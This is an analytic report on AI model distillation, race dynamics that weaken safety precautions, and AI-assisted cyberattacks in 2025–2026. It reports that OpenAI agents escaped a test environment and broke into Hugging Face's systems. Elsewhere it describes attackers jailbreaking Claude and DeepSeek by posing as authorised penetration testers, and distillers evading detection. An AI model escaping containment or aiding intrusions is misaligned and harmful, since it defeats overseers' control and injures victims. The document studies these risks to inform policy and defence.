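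Epoch AI's estimate lies between these positions. It weakly suggests that distillation lets a company get similar results with several times less computing power, though not ten times less. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. If distillation made a company's computing three times as productive, a tenfold disadvantage would shrink to about 3.3-fold. This would be a large benefit, but the company would still need good engineers and a great deal of its own computing power. This estimate seems the most reasonable of the three, although the evidence for it is thin and comes partly from companies that distilled their own models.

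The most direct test of how much copying helps would be to train the same model twice, with and without the copied answers. CNAS points out that outsiders have neither the Chinese companies' data nor the hundreds of millions of dollars that a full-scale test would cost. Smaller experiments are affordable, but their results may not hold for larger models. Test scores are also inconclusive. Chinese models come closer to American ones in programming than on abstract puzzles, perhaps because programming is easier to copy or because companies concentrate on skills they can sell.

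Spending records may also indicate whether a company learns from others, because one that does should need fewer experiments and put a larger share of its research computing into training the final models. Epoch AI found this pattern at MiniMax but not at Z.ai, and considers the evidence inconclusive because it had figures for only three companies.

An effective block on copying would be more informative. If the lag then grew over several releases, especially in the skills that companies had been copying, copying must have mattered. If the lag hardly changed, the companies' own work must explain most of their progress. Analysts would have to account for any change in China's supply of chips over the same period.

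### Defences and their limits

Developers can check who their customers are. Anthropic has tightened its checks on education, security research and start-up accounts, which copiers had often exploited. Stricter checks also put off honest customers. Toner (2026) told the US Senate that AI companies have to balance preventing misuse against keeping their products easy to use.

Copying is easier to detect across many accounts than within one. The accounts in Anthropic's report averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, which a busy programmer could easily reach, but hundreds of them stood out because they sent near-identical prompts about the same narrow skills. Even an accurate detector flags many honest customers when copying is rare. Suppose 1,000 of a million accounts belong to copiers, and a detector catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would flag 950 copiers and 9,990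 honest customers. Those customers might then get worse answers without learning why, because the agencies recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected copiers. According to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026), providers could also move suspects to a weaker model without telling them.

Developers can also hide a model's reasoning, the intermediate steps it writes before answering. These steps are especially useful for training a student model, so Anthropic shows summaries instead. But the final answers are still useful for training, and attempts to hide the reasoning can fail. Townsend (2026) reports in *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* that a flaw at OpenAI let researchers move reasoning from one model to another.

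People copying a model can spread their requests over several companies, so that each company sees only part of the campaign. Anthropic therefore shares warning signs with other developers, cloud companies and the authorities. Privacy commitments limit this sharing. Amazon, for example, promises customers who use Claude through its cloud service that it won't share their prompts or Claude's answers with Anthropic. Many businesses chose the service partly because of that promise, so Amazon can't easily drop it.

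The resale of conversation logs weakens all of these defences. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that foreign developers have bought records of other people's conversations with American models. The original users were real customers with ordinary questions, so they would pass identity checks and their conversations wouldn't trigger a detector. Closing an account after its log has been sold doesn't recover the model's answers. But the logs don't include the model's hidden reasoning, which makes them less useful, and the buyer can't choose the questions. They are therefore probably a poor way to acquire a rare skill, but a good source of ordinary examples of programming and office work.

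### From a closed model to everyone

A company that copies a closed model can publish the copy, which makes the copied abilities available to everyone. Unlike a state that steals weights, the company often has a commercial reason to publish, since a free model attracts users and attention. Several of the six accused companies are leading publishers of open-weight models. Once the weights are public, any refusals the student model has learned offer little protection.

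Publishing a model also makes further copying easier, because other developers can run it themselves, generate as many answers as their computers allow and train on them. The American company Thinking Machines did this legally when it used text from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 in the early training of its Inkling model, according to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*. If Kimi learned some of its skills from Claude, part of Claude's ability may have passed through Kimi to Inkling, an American model that Anthropic does not control.

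Each copy loses some of the original model's abilities, and even the first may lack the hardest skills. A developer's surest defence is to limit who can use a model, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, because few outsiders can then collect its answers. But the developer then loses most of its customers, and according to Interconnects, leading companies are unlikely to stop selling general access to their models. A company could sustain such limits only for its most dangerous models, and only until a rival offered something similar.

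## How competition weakens restraint

A company that delays a model for safety tests, or sells it only to chosen customers, gives up revenue and perhaps its place in the market. How much it can give up depends partly on how close its rivals are. Economists and philosophers have modelled this choice, and the conduct of OpenAI and Anthropic during 2026 provides a rough test of their conclusions.

### The race model

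*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

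A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is "enmity", or how much the team minds the rival winning. The team doesn't care who wins if *e* is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by *D*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can let it win, which is worth *s*(1 − *e*) to the follower. Or the follower can overtake by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − *D*, which is worth about *s* − *D*. It holds back only if

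*s*(1 − *e*) ≥ *s* − *D*, which simplifies to *s* ≤ *D*/*e*.

The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing the race, so it chooses *s* = min(1, *D*/*e*). This matches Armstrong and colleagues' result for teams with full information.

With *e* = 0.5, a lead of 0.2 allows a safety level of 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.6, the follower's expected payoff would be 0.3 if it let the leader win and about 0.4 if it overtook, so it would overtake. At a safety level of 0.4, both options give the follower 0.2, so it gains nothing by overtaking. A lead of 0.05 allows a safety level of only 0.1, which raises the chance of disaster to 90%.

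The model expresses the lead as a fraction of the delay that complete precautions would cause. If that delay were 20 months for an AI system, a lead of 0.2 would be four months and a lead of 0.05 would be one month. A leader four months ahead could spend eight months on precautions, while a leader one month ahead could spend only two. Each could spend twice its lead because the follower also fears a disaster and takes some precautions of its own.

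### More teams and more information

Armstrong and colleagues also work out the average risk when chance decides how capable each team is. They draw every team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. If µ is large, skill mostly decides the race and a team gains little by cutting precautions. If µ is small, recklessness can easily make up for a lack of skill. With both *e* and µ set at 0.5, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

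| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 50% | 80% |
| Only its own capability | 78% | 86% |
| Every team's capability | 67% | 83% |

Extra teams usually make the race more dangerous. When every team knows where the others stand, this is because the average gap between the best two teams shrinks as more teams join. The gap is µ/(*n* + 1), where *n* is the number of teams, so it falls from 0.17 with two teams to 0.08 with five. But extra teams can lower the risk if capability matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team seldom wins against many others.

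The race is safest when no team knows how capable any of them is, because a team that knows a rival is close has a reason to cut precautions when doing so could decide the race. Which of the other two cases is more dangerous depends on the model's parameters. Full information can become the most dangerous when there is more enmity between teams or when skill matters more.

### How proliferation shortens the lead

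Publication, theft and distillation let followers start from something close to the leader's latest work. The leader's capability stays the same, but its lead, *D*, shrinks. In the example above, if copying reduced the lead from four months to one, the leader's safety would fall from 0.4 to 0.1.

Extra testing also uses up a larger share of a company's commercial lead when that lead is short. If a company can sell a new model for four months before a free one matches it, a month of extra testing may use up a quarter of that time. With a year's lead, it would use up a twelfth. The loss is smaller when competitors need the new model's published answers to catch up, because a later release then delays them too.

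Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, concludes by contrast that an ideal form of openness would lead companies to slow down voluntarily to the pace they would have chosen jointly. In his model, if every company published its findings at once, none could get ahead by working faster. Each company's research would also move all of them forward together, so each would bear the full risk that its own work added.

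The two models disagree because they assume different things about who benefits when a team rushes. In the older model, the team keeps its gain and can win with it, so teams take almost no safety precautions when leads are near zero. Under Gan's ideal openness, everyone shares the gain immediately, so rushing gives no team an advantage. The present market is much closer to the older model. Followers publish finished weights, usually months behind the frontier, while leaders keep their weights and methods private. Gan acknowledges that delays and private research partly restore the incentive to race, and that his model leaves out foreign rivals who would read the published findings. Today's open releases therefore shorten leads, but developers still benefit from rushing.

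### Where the assumptions fail

AI companies can share a market, and customers can switch to a later model, so the first company to finish may not be the only winner. Gan therefore assumes that finishing early improves a company's odds of commercial leadership but doesn't guarantee it. In his main case, three companies compete, and a one-year head start multiplies a company's odds against a rival by 2.5. The race runs from an AI that automates machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field.

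The three companies get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If they followed a common rule that served their joint interest, they would take 69 months and the chance would be 6%. A catastrophe at any company ruins all three, but each counts only a third of the danger its own speed adds, while keeping the whole benefit of finishing earlier. A racing company accepts another month of delay only if it cuts the accumulated hazard by at least 8.3 percentage points, whereas companies acting together would accept it for a cut of 0.25 points.

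If a head start counted for half as much, the chance of catastrophe in the race would fall from 75% to 49%. If it counted for twice as much, the chance would rise to 81%. With two companies racing, the chance would be 53%, and with four it would be 81%. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of the contest so that three companies would race at that speed. He did not estimate any of this from data, so the direction of the effects is more believable than their size. When he starts from 25% instead of 75%, the common rule still reduces the risk, to about 4%.

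As dangerous models spread to more companies and private users, the danger grows that one of them will carelessly cause a disaster, and the leader's precautions can't prevent this. The race model also leaves out this danger because it assumes a single winner. Only the first AI can cause a disaster in the model, so the losers' precautions don't matter.

Safety work often slows a company down, but some of it also helps the company compete. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI's new monitoring added about 20% to the computing it needed. But a model that misleads its users is a worse product, so preventing this also has commercial value. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that good practices also help a company recruit. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose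 Anthropic, and says those companies then become much more interested in it. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that this happens, but objects that Anthropic's example also encourages others to race towards superintelligence.

Competition probably supports precautions that customers can see and want, such as those that make a model honest and reliable. It is most likely to weaken precautions that mostly benefit other people, such as better protection of weights or tests of whether a model could help someone build biological weapons, because customers have little reason to pay for them.

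Speed also does harm that the race model leaves out. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that researchers need time with AI systems at each level of capability to learn how to make them safe. A race shortens that time, so hurried developers know less about which precautions work, in addition to being less careful.

**No agreements.** In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team chooses its safety level once. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can change speed at any time and respond to each other. Knowledge of how to make AI safe advances at a steady rate, and disaster becomes possible whenever the more capable firm's AI gets ahead of that knowledge. Each firm earns more as its own capability rises and less as its rival's capability rises.

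If the risk of disaster is low enough, both firms race. If it is high enough, both hold back even without government intervention, because neither wants to lose its future profits. At intermediate levels of risk, either racing or restraint can persist, depending on what each firm expects the other to do. Restraint is easier to sustain when safety improves faster or firms are more patient about profits.

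Restraint is harder to keep up if a firm can hide its progress until release, because a firm that cheats can then build a large lead before its rival reacts. The finding that information makes a race more dangerous applies when teams choose only once, since they then use knowledge of a rival's position mainly to judge when cutting precautions is worthwhile. When firms choose repeatedly, as in Fudenberg and Koh's version, the same knowledge lets them respond to a breach. That version is closer to the situation of AI companies, which train one model after another, and it gives them a practical reason to admit outside inspectors. OpenAI has agreed to let four independent evaluators study some of its internal models and systems, although thezvi complains that the leading companies have not given evaluators all the access they promised.

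Companies could also agree in advance to share the winnings. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) adds such a commitment to the race model. Losing then hurts less, which has much the same effect as lower enmity. If enmity (*e*) fell from 0.5 to 0.25, a leader with a lead of 0.05 could maintain a safety level of 0.2 instead of 0.1.

Such agreements get harder as the number of capable developers grows, because each newcomer has to join. In Gan's model, when one of three companies slows to the common pace alone, the other two cut the share of computing they spend on capability research only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction that a rule binding all three would achieve.

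The race model assumes no liability, so a team that causes a disaster loses only the prize. If the team must also pay a penalty *L*, measured on the same scale as the prize, repeating the follower's comparison gives a safety level of (*D* + *L* + *DL*)/(*e* + *L*), up to a maximum of 1. With *e* = 0.5 and a lead of *D* = 0.05, a penalty worth half the prize raises the leader's safety from 0.1 to about 0.58. The penalty makes a reckless victory unattractive to the follower, which lets the leader slow down.

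Such penalties have become more plausible. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over 80 incidents that the state's attorney general said showed a "loss of control". The state also accused the company of putting growth before safety. Amodei wants AI companies to be liable when they fail to take reasonable care, but thinks liability alone won't make them safe. One reason is that a company can't pay for a catastrophe that costs more than the company is worth. Liability should therefore do more to prevent hacking incidents than pandemics.

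Companies may also behave less calmly than any of these models assume. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a laboratory game in which a safe move took players forward one step and an unsafe move one and a half. Players' unsafe moves depended not only on their appetite for risk but also on their early habits, their opponent's conduct and their fear of falling behind. The game had no regulators, shareholders or safety staff, so it is weak evidence about companies, but it suggests that a narrowing lead can provoke risk-taking even in people who don't seek risk.

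### Policies that depend on rivals

The written policies of the two leading companies fit the race model quite well. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the precautions it takes as its models become more dangerous, and dropped the commitment to pause development when safeguards are inadequate. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is close to the model's rule *s* = *D*/*e*, in which caution falls as the lead shrinks.

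The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk has really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. These conditions make the clause much narrower than permission to copy the least careful developer, but they still rely on marginal-risk reasoning, under which small adjustments can add up to a large one.

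Open release makes such clauses more important. If a closed rival drops its safeguards, it can later restore them, and OpenAI could then restore its own. But a rival that publishes the weights of a dangerous model cannot recall them, so the argument for lower requirements becomes permanent. The least cautious publisher could therefore influence how companies that don't publish their weights protect their models.

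The argument for these policies is that a careful company that withholds a dangerous capability loses customers and prevents little harm if the capability is already freely available. But several companies may each wait for another to move first, and each may treat an ambiguous release as permission to follow. A rule that depends on what rivals do therefore needs someone other than the company to decide when its condition has been met.

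### The pauses of 2026

The companies' actions later in the year fit the model less well. In July, OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI responded by pausing reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it planned to deploy, and said it was ready to slow down again if it couldn't ensure enough control, according to the Bulgarian newspaper Standart's *Най-новият изкуствен интелект прави чудеса. От днес е на пазара*.

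On 12 September, Amodei published an essay urging the industry to slow the development of frontier AI. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that within nine hours the four biggest AI companies had endorsed slower development. An open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed for a slower pace. According to Fudenberg and Koh, more than 1,300 computer scientists signed it. They also note critics' warning that government intervention might mainly protect the companies already ahead.

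AI companies give up little by endorsing a slower pace. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) lists competition at home and abroad, the pursuit of profit and opposition from President Trump as obstacles to a coordinated slowdown. The voluntary White House Accord that leading companies signed later in September doesn't limit how fast they can develop AI.

Some companies acted with restraint. OpenAI called off the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed safety and alignment tests, including tests of honesty (Stanciuc, *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*, 2026). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, says the company now requires a safety review before a model can move from research to internal use and from there to customers. It also says that frontier training should be done without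 live internet access. OpenAI acknowledges that the new requirements slow its releases.

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would postpone pretraining its next flagship model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long, expensive first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), Amodei said that no safety incident had caused the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if security had not improved enough by January. Dozens of engineers had already moved from improving capabilities to safety, monitoring and related work, and the company was moving more than 100 other employees. Smaller research projects continued and will make up for some of the lost time.

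These decisions count against the more extreme claim that competition makes restraint impossible. OpenAI held back a nearly finished product, which is expensive. Anthropic announced its delay eleven days after a stock market listing that raised $81.3 billion, when new shareholders might have preferred good news.

These pauses are less clear evidence against the race model itself, which predicts that a company with a lead will give up some of it for safety. If open-weight models trail by about four months, OpenAI's two-week pause used up roughly an eighth of that lead and Anthropic's six-week pause about a third, so neither was long enough for open-weight developers to catch up. The companies' leads over each other are smaller and harder to measure, and the pauses may have used up a larger share of them. A pause longer than the company's lead, or one by a company that is already behind, would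 be clearer evidence against the model.

The July incident also changed what the companies had to fear, because it damaged OpenAI's own systems as well as Hugging Face's and led to an expensive lawsuit. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a higher risk of disaster can move firms from racing to restraint even if they care only about profit. If that is what happened, the restraint may fade as the memory of the incident does. Anthropic's delay is better evidence of lasting restraint, if Amodei's account of the reason for it is accurate.

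Meanwhile, on 4 November, Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro while GPT-6.1 Astra was still unreleased. If the leaders made no progress for six weeks while followers such as Moonshot kept going, a 17-week lead would shrink to 11 weeks, and the leaders would find it harder to pause again. This is probably why the companies want rules that bind everyone. Amodei wrote in his November essay that making safety measures law was "the only way to ensure widespread compliance", as quoted by UA.News. A few hours later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed flexible limits on how far a superintelligence could exceed human intelligence.

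### Giving away what the leader sells

Followers have a commercial reason to publish their weights. A company with few customers loses little revenue by making its model free, and doing so can hurt a leader whose income depends on selling a similar one. Suppose a follower could earn $200 million a year from a closed model, while the leader earns $10 billion. Publishing costs the follower at most $200 million a year. If the free model forces the leader to cut its prices by 10%, the leader loses $1 billion a year.

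The follower also gains users and a reputation. ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology, calls openness the "secret sauce" of China's AI companies. They published their weights and designs, which won them trust and customers around the world "at the cost of revenue".

Companies that sell chips or rent out computing have a different reason to favor free models. A customer who pays less for the model can pay for more computing. For example, a business might spend $6 million a year on access to a model and $4 million on computing. If it switches to a free model and spends half of the saving on more computing, its computing bill rises to $7 million. Nvidia, which sells chips, and Amazon and Alibaba, which rent out computing, all publish open-weight models. They may have other motives, but they can profit from a model without charging for it, which Anthropic can't easily do.

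A free model affects safety in two opposite ways. It shortens the leader's lead, which leaves less time for precautions, but it also lowers the winner's profits, which makes winning less important. In the race model, a release that halved both *D* and *e* would leave the leader's safety unchanged. The second effect could be large. In Gan's model, if the prize for commercial leadership fell from a half to a quarter of the industry's final value, the chance of catastrophe in the race would drop from 75% to 49%. But leaders could also respond to falling prices by hurrying out the next model, since only a new capability would still command a high price.

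Companies release models this openly only while it suits them. A follower that catches up has more to sell, so it loses more by giving its models away. Governments may also restrict open releases. On 16 October 2026, China's Commerce Ministry proposed export licences for the weights of its most advanced models. According to ChinaTalk, the draft covers any model that has at least 2 trillion weights, was trained with at least 10²⁶ calculations, or ranks among the world's top ten on one of several measures. Kimi K3 is above the size threshold. Companies must already register such exports while the ministry considers the final rule.

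The draft exempts technology that is already public, which gives developers a reason to publish large models before the rule takes effect. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro less than three weeks after the announcement, although the timing alone doesn't show that the draft sped up the release. Any restriction on publication that is announced in advance and exempts existing releases creates the same incentive, and could cause a burst of the releases it was meant to control.

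## Cyberattacks when capable models are widely held

Hacking is the best publicly documented form of AI misuse. Between November 2025 and November 2026, companies and government agencies described a series of break-ins in which language models did much of the hacking. Some attackers used closed models, some used open-weight ones and several used both, so the record gives a rough idea of what publishing weights has changed.

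### What a model adds to an attack

An attacker breaking into a network has many small jobs to do, such as finding a way in, working out what is there, gaining wider access and copying the data. Most of these jobs are routine, but someone has to read each result and decide what to try next, so a group used to be able to attack only as many targets as its skilled people had time for. With a suitable harness, a model can do most of the reading and deciding. A person sets the goal, one agent (a copy of the model with its own task) divides up the work, and other agents carry it out and add what they learn to a shared record.

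AI agents can issue commands much faster than people can. Adam Meyers of the American security company CrowdStrike said that a person at a keyboard typically issued up to 40 commands an hour, while agents could exceed 1,500 (The Vanguard USA, 2026). Agents do not make progress proportionally faster, because they work largely by trial and error and many of their commands fail.

Cheaper attempts also make more targets worth attacking. Suppose an attempt costs an extortion gang $5,000 in skilled labour and succeeds one time in twenty. The gang makes money only if a success brings in more than $100,000. If a model cuts the cost to $200, the gang breaks even at $4,000, and a dental practice or a village school becomes worth attacking. A less capable model that succeeded only one time in a hundred would still lower the break-even point to $20,000.

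Models also reduce the skill an attacker needs. In an alert on 13 November 2026, the FBI warned that one attack harness let people "with minimal technical expertise" run complex operations against several targets at once, according to The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* (2026).

Attack methods have changed little. Anthropic's *attack navigator* covers 13,873 observations of malicious activity, and all of them fit categories in MITRE ATT&CK, the standard catalogue of hacking techniques. But the catalogue had no category for an AI agent that coordinates the techniques and changes course by itself.

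### The espionage campaign of 2025

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed the first well-documented case of an AI model carrying out most of a cyberattack. In September, it had noticed a group it calls GTG-1002, which it attributed to the Chinese state, using Claude to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. A few of the attacks succeeded. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the work, while people stepped in at four to six important decisions per campaign.

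The hackers had to hide their purpose from Claude, so they presented the work as a routine penetration test, in which a company pays experts to attack its own systems and report the weaknesses, as Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* explains. Claude's mistakes also slowed them down. The model sometimes reported finding passwords that did not work, so they had to check its results.

Outsiders cannot verify the 80–90% estimate because only Anthropic had the logs. But because Claude is a closed model, Anthropic had logs to examine and could close the accounts and warn the victims. The campaign is not known to have used open-weight models.

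### Four groups in the summer of 2026

CrowdStrike later found four more groups that had used models in attacks between May and August 2026. WIRED reported the findings in October, and Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says Four Hacking Groups Used Claude and DeepSeek Models* (2026) summarises the WIRED article. One group, which worked in Spanish and English, compromised at least 15 organisations while targeting Argentine health care. A Chinese-speaking group broke into government systems in Brazil and Colombia. The other two, which worked in Russian and Indonesian, had less technical skill and relied on basic public tools, but still broke into several targets.

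The groups mostly used versions of Claude, along with DeepSeek's models. They often got past the safeguards by claiming that the work was authorised testing, and some added files that seemed to prove it. They also switched between models to exploit differences in their safeguards. They almost always used older models, which suggests that access to the newest ones was not what limited them.

According to Meyers, the groups attacked common, preventable weaknesses faster and in larger numbers than people could have alone. They used no new vulnerabilities. People still did some of the early searching, then used the models to attack at scale.

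CrowdStrike could study these groups because all four had left their AI systems open to anyone on the internet. This provided unusually direct evidence, but from an unrepresentative sample. More careful attackers don't leave their servers open, and those who run a downloaded model on private machines are even harder to find. Claude's predominance among the four groups is therefore weak evidence about what attackers in general use.

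### ARTEX

ARTEX, the harness in the FBI's alert, connects a model to ordinary penetration-testing tools. It has no model of its own and can work with closed or open-weight ones. A user called Autumn-27 published it on the code-sharing site GitHub in July 2026. iTnews reported that by late August, Google's threat researchers were finding it in real break-ins, including some by extortion gangs.

Three campaigns made ARTEX widely known in October. The first targeted South Korean financial institutions, and the attacker copied personal information on about 67,000 people. CrowdStrike thought a single person in China was probably responsible, with no confirmed link to the state. If so, this is the clearest case of AI letting one person do work that once needed a team, although nobody has ruled out that this person could have done it more slowly without AI.

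Microsoft attributed the second campaign to Storm-0940, a group aligned with the Chinese state. The group obtained credentials for a backup service run by the software company ConnectWise. Thousands of customers had authorised the service to enter their Microsoft cloud accounts, so controlling it offered a way into all of them. ARTEX then tried to sign in to more than 2,250 customers' systems. The FBI's alert describes these as successful intrusions, but Microsoft counts them as attempts. Infobae's *Hackers vinculados a China usaron un sistema de IA* (2026) reports that the security company Huntress confirmed unauthorised entry to 162 corporate accounts.

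Microsoft said that most of Storm-0940's targeting failed. But Greig (2026), in *Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents*, reports that in several successful cases the group gained privileged access less than three hours after first targeting an organisation. The rate of 2,900 sign-in attempts a minute is weaker evidence of AI's effect, because simple programs could guess passwords that fast long before language models existed. The model contributed by deciding what to do once a sign-in worked.

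The ConnectWise attack also shows how hacking could become volatile as well as costly. A single stolen credential can give attackers access to a thousand companies in one afternoon, and faster AI agents leave defenders less time to cut off that access after the first victims notice.

The third campaign was by Vapor Panda, an espionage group that CrowdStrike has linked to China and followed since 2021. News reports often combine its figures, although they count different things:

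| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| More than 200 | Organisations the group targeted |
| At least 14 | Countries where one ARTEX control server directed attacks |
| 11 days | Period in which CrowdStrike observed that server's attacks |
| About 140 | Targets compromised, by CrowdStrike's statement to the news site CyberScoop |
| 9 | Organisations where CrowdStrike confirmed activity after the break-in |

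The figure of 140 is about 70% of the targets and includes cases where CrowdStrike had only moderate confidence that the intrusion succeeded. The nine confirmed cases are less than 5%. The true number of serious break-ins probably lies between the two, but nobody outside CrowdStrike can say where. Either figure would be impressive for 11 days' work, but only the higher one would mean that most of the targeted organisations failed to keep the group out.

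People remained in charge of the attacks. Recovered transcripts show an operator giving instructions in Chinese when the agents reached important decisions, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026). In one attack, on a Greek government body, the AI saved labour but depended on secrets stolen years earlier. The operator supplied a file copied from the organisation's mail server in 2022. It contained keys that had probably never been replaced, and the agent used them to read the organisation's email. The operator also supplied a key from a 2024 leak, which helped the agent reach the internal network.

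Autumn-27 withdrew ARTEX on 8 October, condemned its misuse and denied any part in the attacks, according to Republic World's *China-Aligned Hackers Used AI Tool To Target Over 2,250 Cloud Environments Worldwide*. Vapor Panda started using it nine days later. Copies still circulate. ThreatBook, a Chinese security company that has claimed ownership of ARTEX, sells a commercial version. By November, Microsoft had seen at least six groups using ARTEX, including Chinese and North Korean ones, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026). Microsoft does not link ThreatBook to the attacks.

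A published harness is as hard to recall as published weights. It is also much smaller, needs no special hardware and improves any model connected to it. Even recalling every copy would have achieved little, because attackers have other harnesses. In a separate campaign against schools and universities in Africa and Latin America, the attackers used another open-source harness, CyberStrikeAI. They broke in by hand and then installed an agent, which helped them take over administrators' accounts in three to four days.

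### How reliable the record is

Security companies supply most of this evidence, and they sell protection against the attacks they describe. CrowdStrike's advice to possible victims of Vapor Panda includes installing software such as its own, as National Law Review's *VAPOR PANDA Using AI Pen Testing Platform to Enhance Hacking Speed* (2026) notes. The larger numbers therefore call for caution, but there is little reason to doubt that the campaigns happened, since Microsoft, Google, Amazon and CrowdStrike compete with each other and all found ARTEX in use, and ConnectWise acknowledged the attack on its own service.

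Governments have independently confirmed little. The head of Greece's cybersecurity authority said that a known Chinese group had attacked the foreign ministry, according to Proto Thema's *Οι Κινέζοι χάκερ Vapor Panda πίσω από την κυνβερνοεπίθεση στο ΥΠΕΞ*. The newspaper links this attack to the Greek case in CrowdStrike's account. The link is plausible, but CrowdStrike did not name the Greek organisation.

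Trends are harder to establish than individual cases. CrowdStrike counted roughly 45 attacks by AI agents in September 2026 and 126 in October before the month had ended. ARTEX leaves its own name in files and accounts, so some of the increase may have come from investigators learning what to look for. In August, the Taiwanese company TeamT5 said that Chinese state-affiliated groups had more than doubled their attacks since they began using AI (Bloomberg, *China's Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say*, 2026). It is unclear how much of that increase AI caused, since the groups may also have grown or received new orders.

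Experts also disagree about how worrying the attacks are. Rohit Nambiar of Google described the activity his team had seen as a "warning shot" from low-skilled attackers, and said there was no evidence yet of fully autonomous hacking without a person involved. CrowdStrike considers Vapor Panda a sophisticated group that AI made faster. Both may be right, since ARTEX has had many users. But an important exception to Nambiar's point about autonomy came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without a human hacker having chosen the target. Those agents ran on some of the most capable models, so ordinary attackers may gain the same ability as open-weight models catch up.

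### What open weights changed

An attack that used a Chinese model didn't necessarily depend on open weights. DeepSeek, for example, publishes its weights but also sells access through its own service. It could cut off an attacker who uses that service, as Anthropic cut off GTG-1002, but not one who runs a private copy.

Open weights probably made a modest difference in the summer campaigns. The four groups relied mainly on Claude, and DeepSeek gave them a second option when Claude refused or cost too much. In the South Korean case, researchers found records of Claude sessions on the attacker's server, so a closed model helped there too.

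Storm-0940's use of ARTEX does not show which model it used, because the harness works with any model. Vapor Panda mainly used DeepSeek, along with a commercial model that CrowdStrike could not identify. The group may have run models on its own machines, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *China-linked hackers target Korean foreign policy organizations using AI tools*. If it did, open weights mattered most in this case, because no AI company could have seen or stopped the attack.

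Running a private copy may also have saved the group a lot of money. The planning agents used about 1.4 billion input tokens in a single intrusion. That would cost $140 at an illustrative price of 10 cents per million tokens, or $7,000 at $5 per million. A state can afford either amount, but an extortion gang that attacks hundreds of small firms can't spend $7,000 on each.

The FBI says DeepSeek's cheaper models dominate on the ARTEX servers that investigators have examined because they are capable enough, cost little, and show no noticeable safeguards when a user describes the work as penetration testing. Competition between hosting companies helps keep the price low. The weak safeguards are partly DeepSeek's choice. It could monitor its own service and train its models to refuse more requests, but neither step would reliably restrain people with private copies.

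Attackers can also gain access to closed models by stealing customers' keys. Amazon described a campaign in which attackers stole the keys that customers use to pay for AI models, then used them to run agents that searched for more keys. The attackers' use is billed to the customer and appears under the customer's name. The provider can cancel a stolen key, but only after someone notices the theft.

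Open weights have so far made AI-assisted hacking cheaper and harder to monitor, but the basic ability was available without them. They should matter more if closed developers improve their safeguards, because that would widen the gap between a monitored model and a private copy. They would also matter more if open-weight models gained skills that closed developers now restrict to selected customers, as with Mythos Preview.

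### Why more effort can help attackers first

Attackers and defenders both gain from better AI, so the overall effect depends on who gains more. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe asked what happens when both sides invest more in a contest while the technology stays the same. They found that, in simple models of cyberattacks and of ground invasions, extra investment favours the attacker when investment is low and the defender when it is high. They call this offensive-then-defensive scaling, and suggest that it may apply to uses of AI that amount to doing more of what people already do.

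Suppose a program has ten serious flaws. Attackers and defenders search for them independently, and each side has the same chance, *p*, of finding any given flaw. Defenders repair whatever they find, so attackers can use a flaw only if they find it and the defenders miss it, which has a probability of *p*(1 − *p*). The chance that at least one of the ten is usable is 1 − (1 − *p*(1 − *p*))^10.

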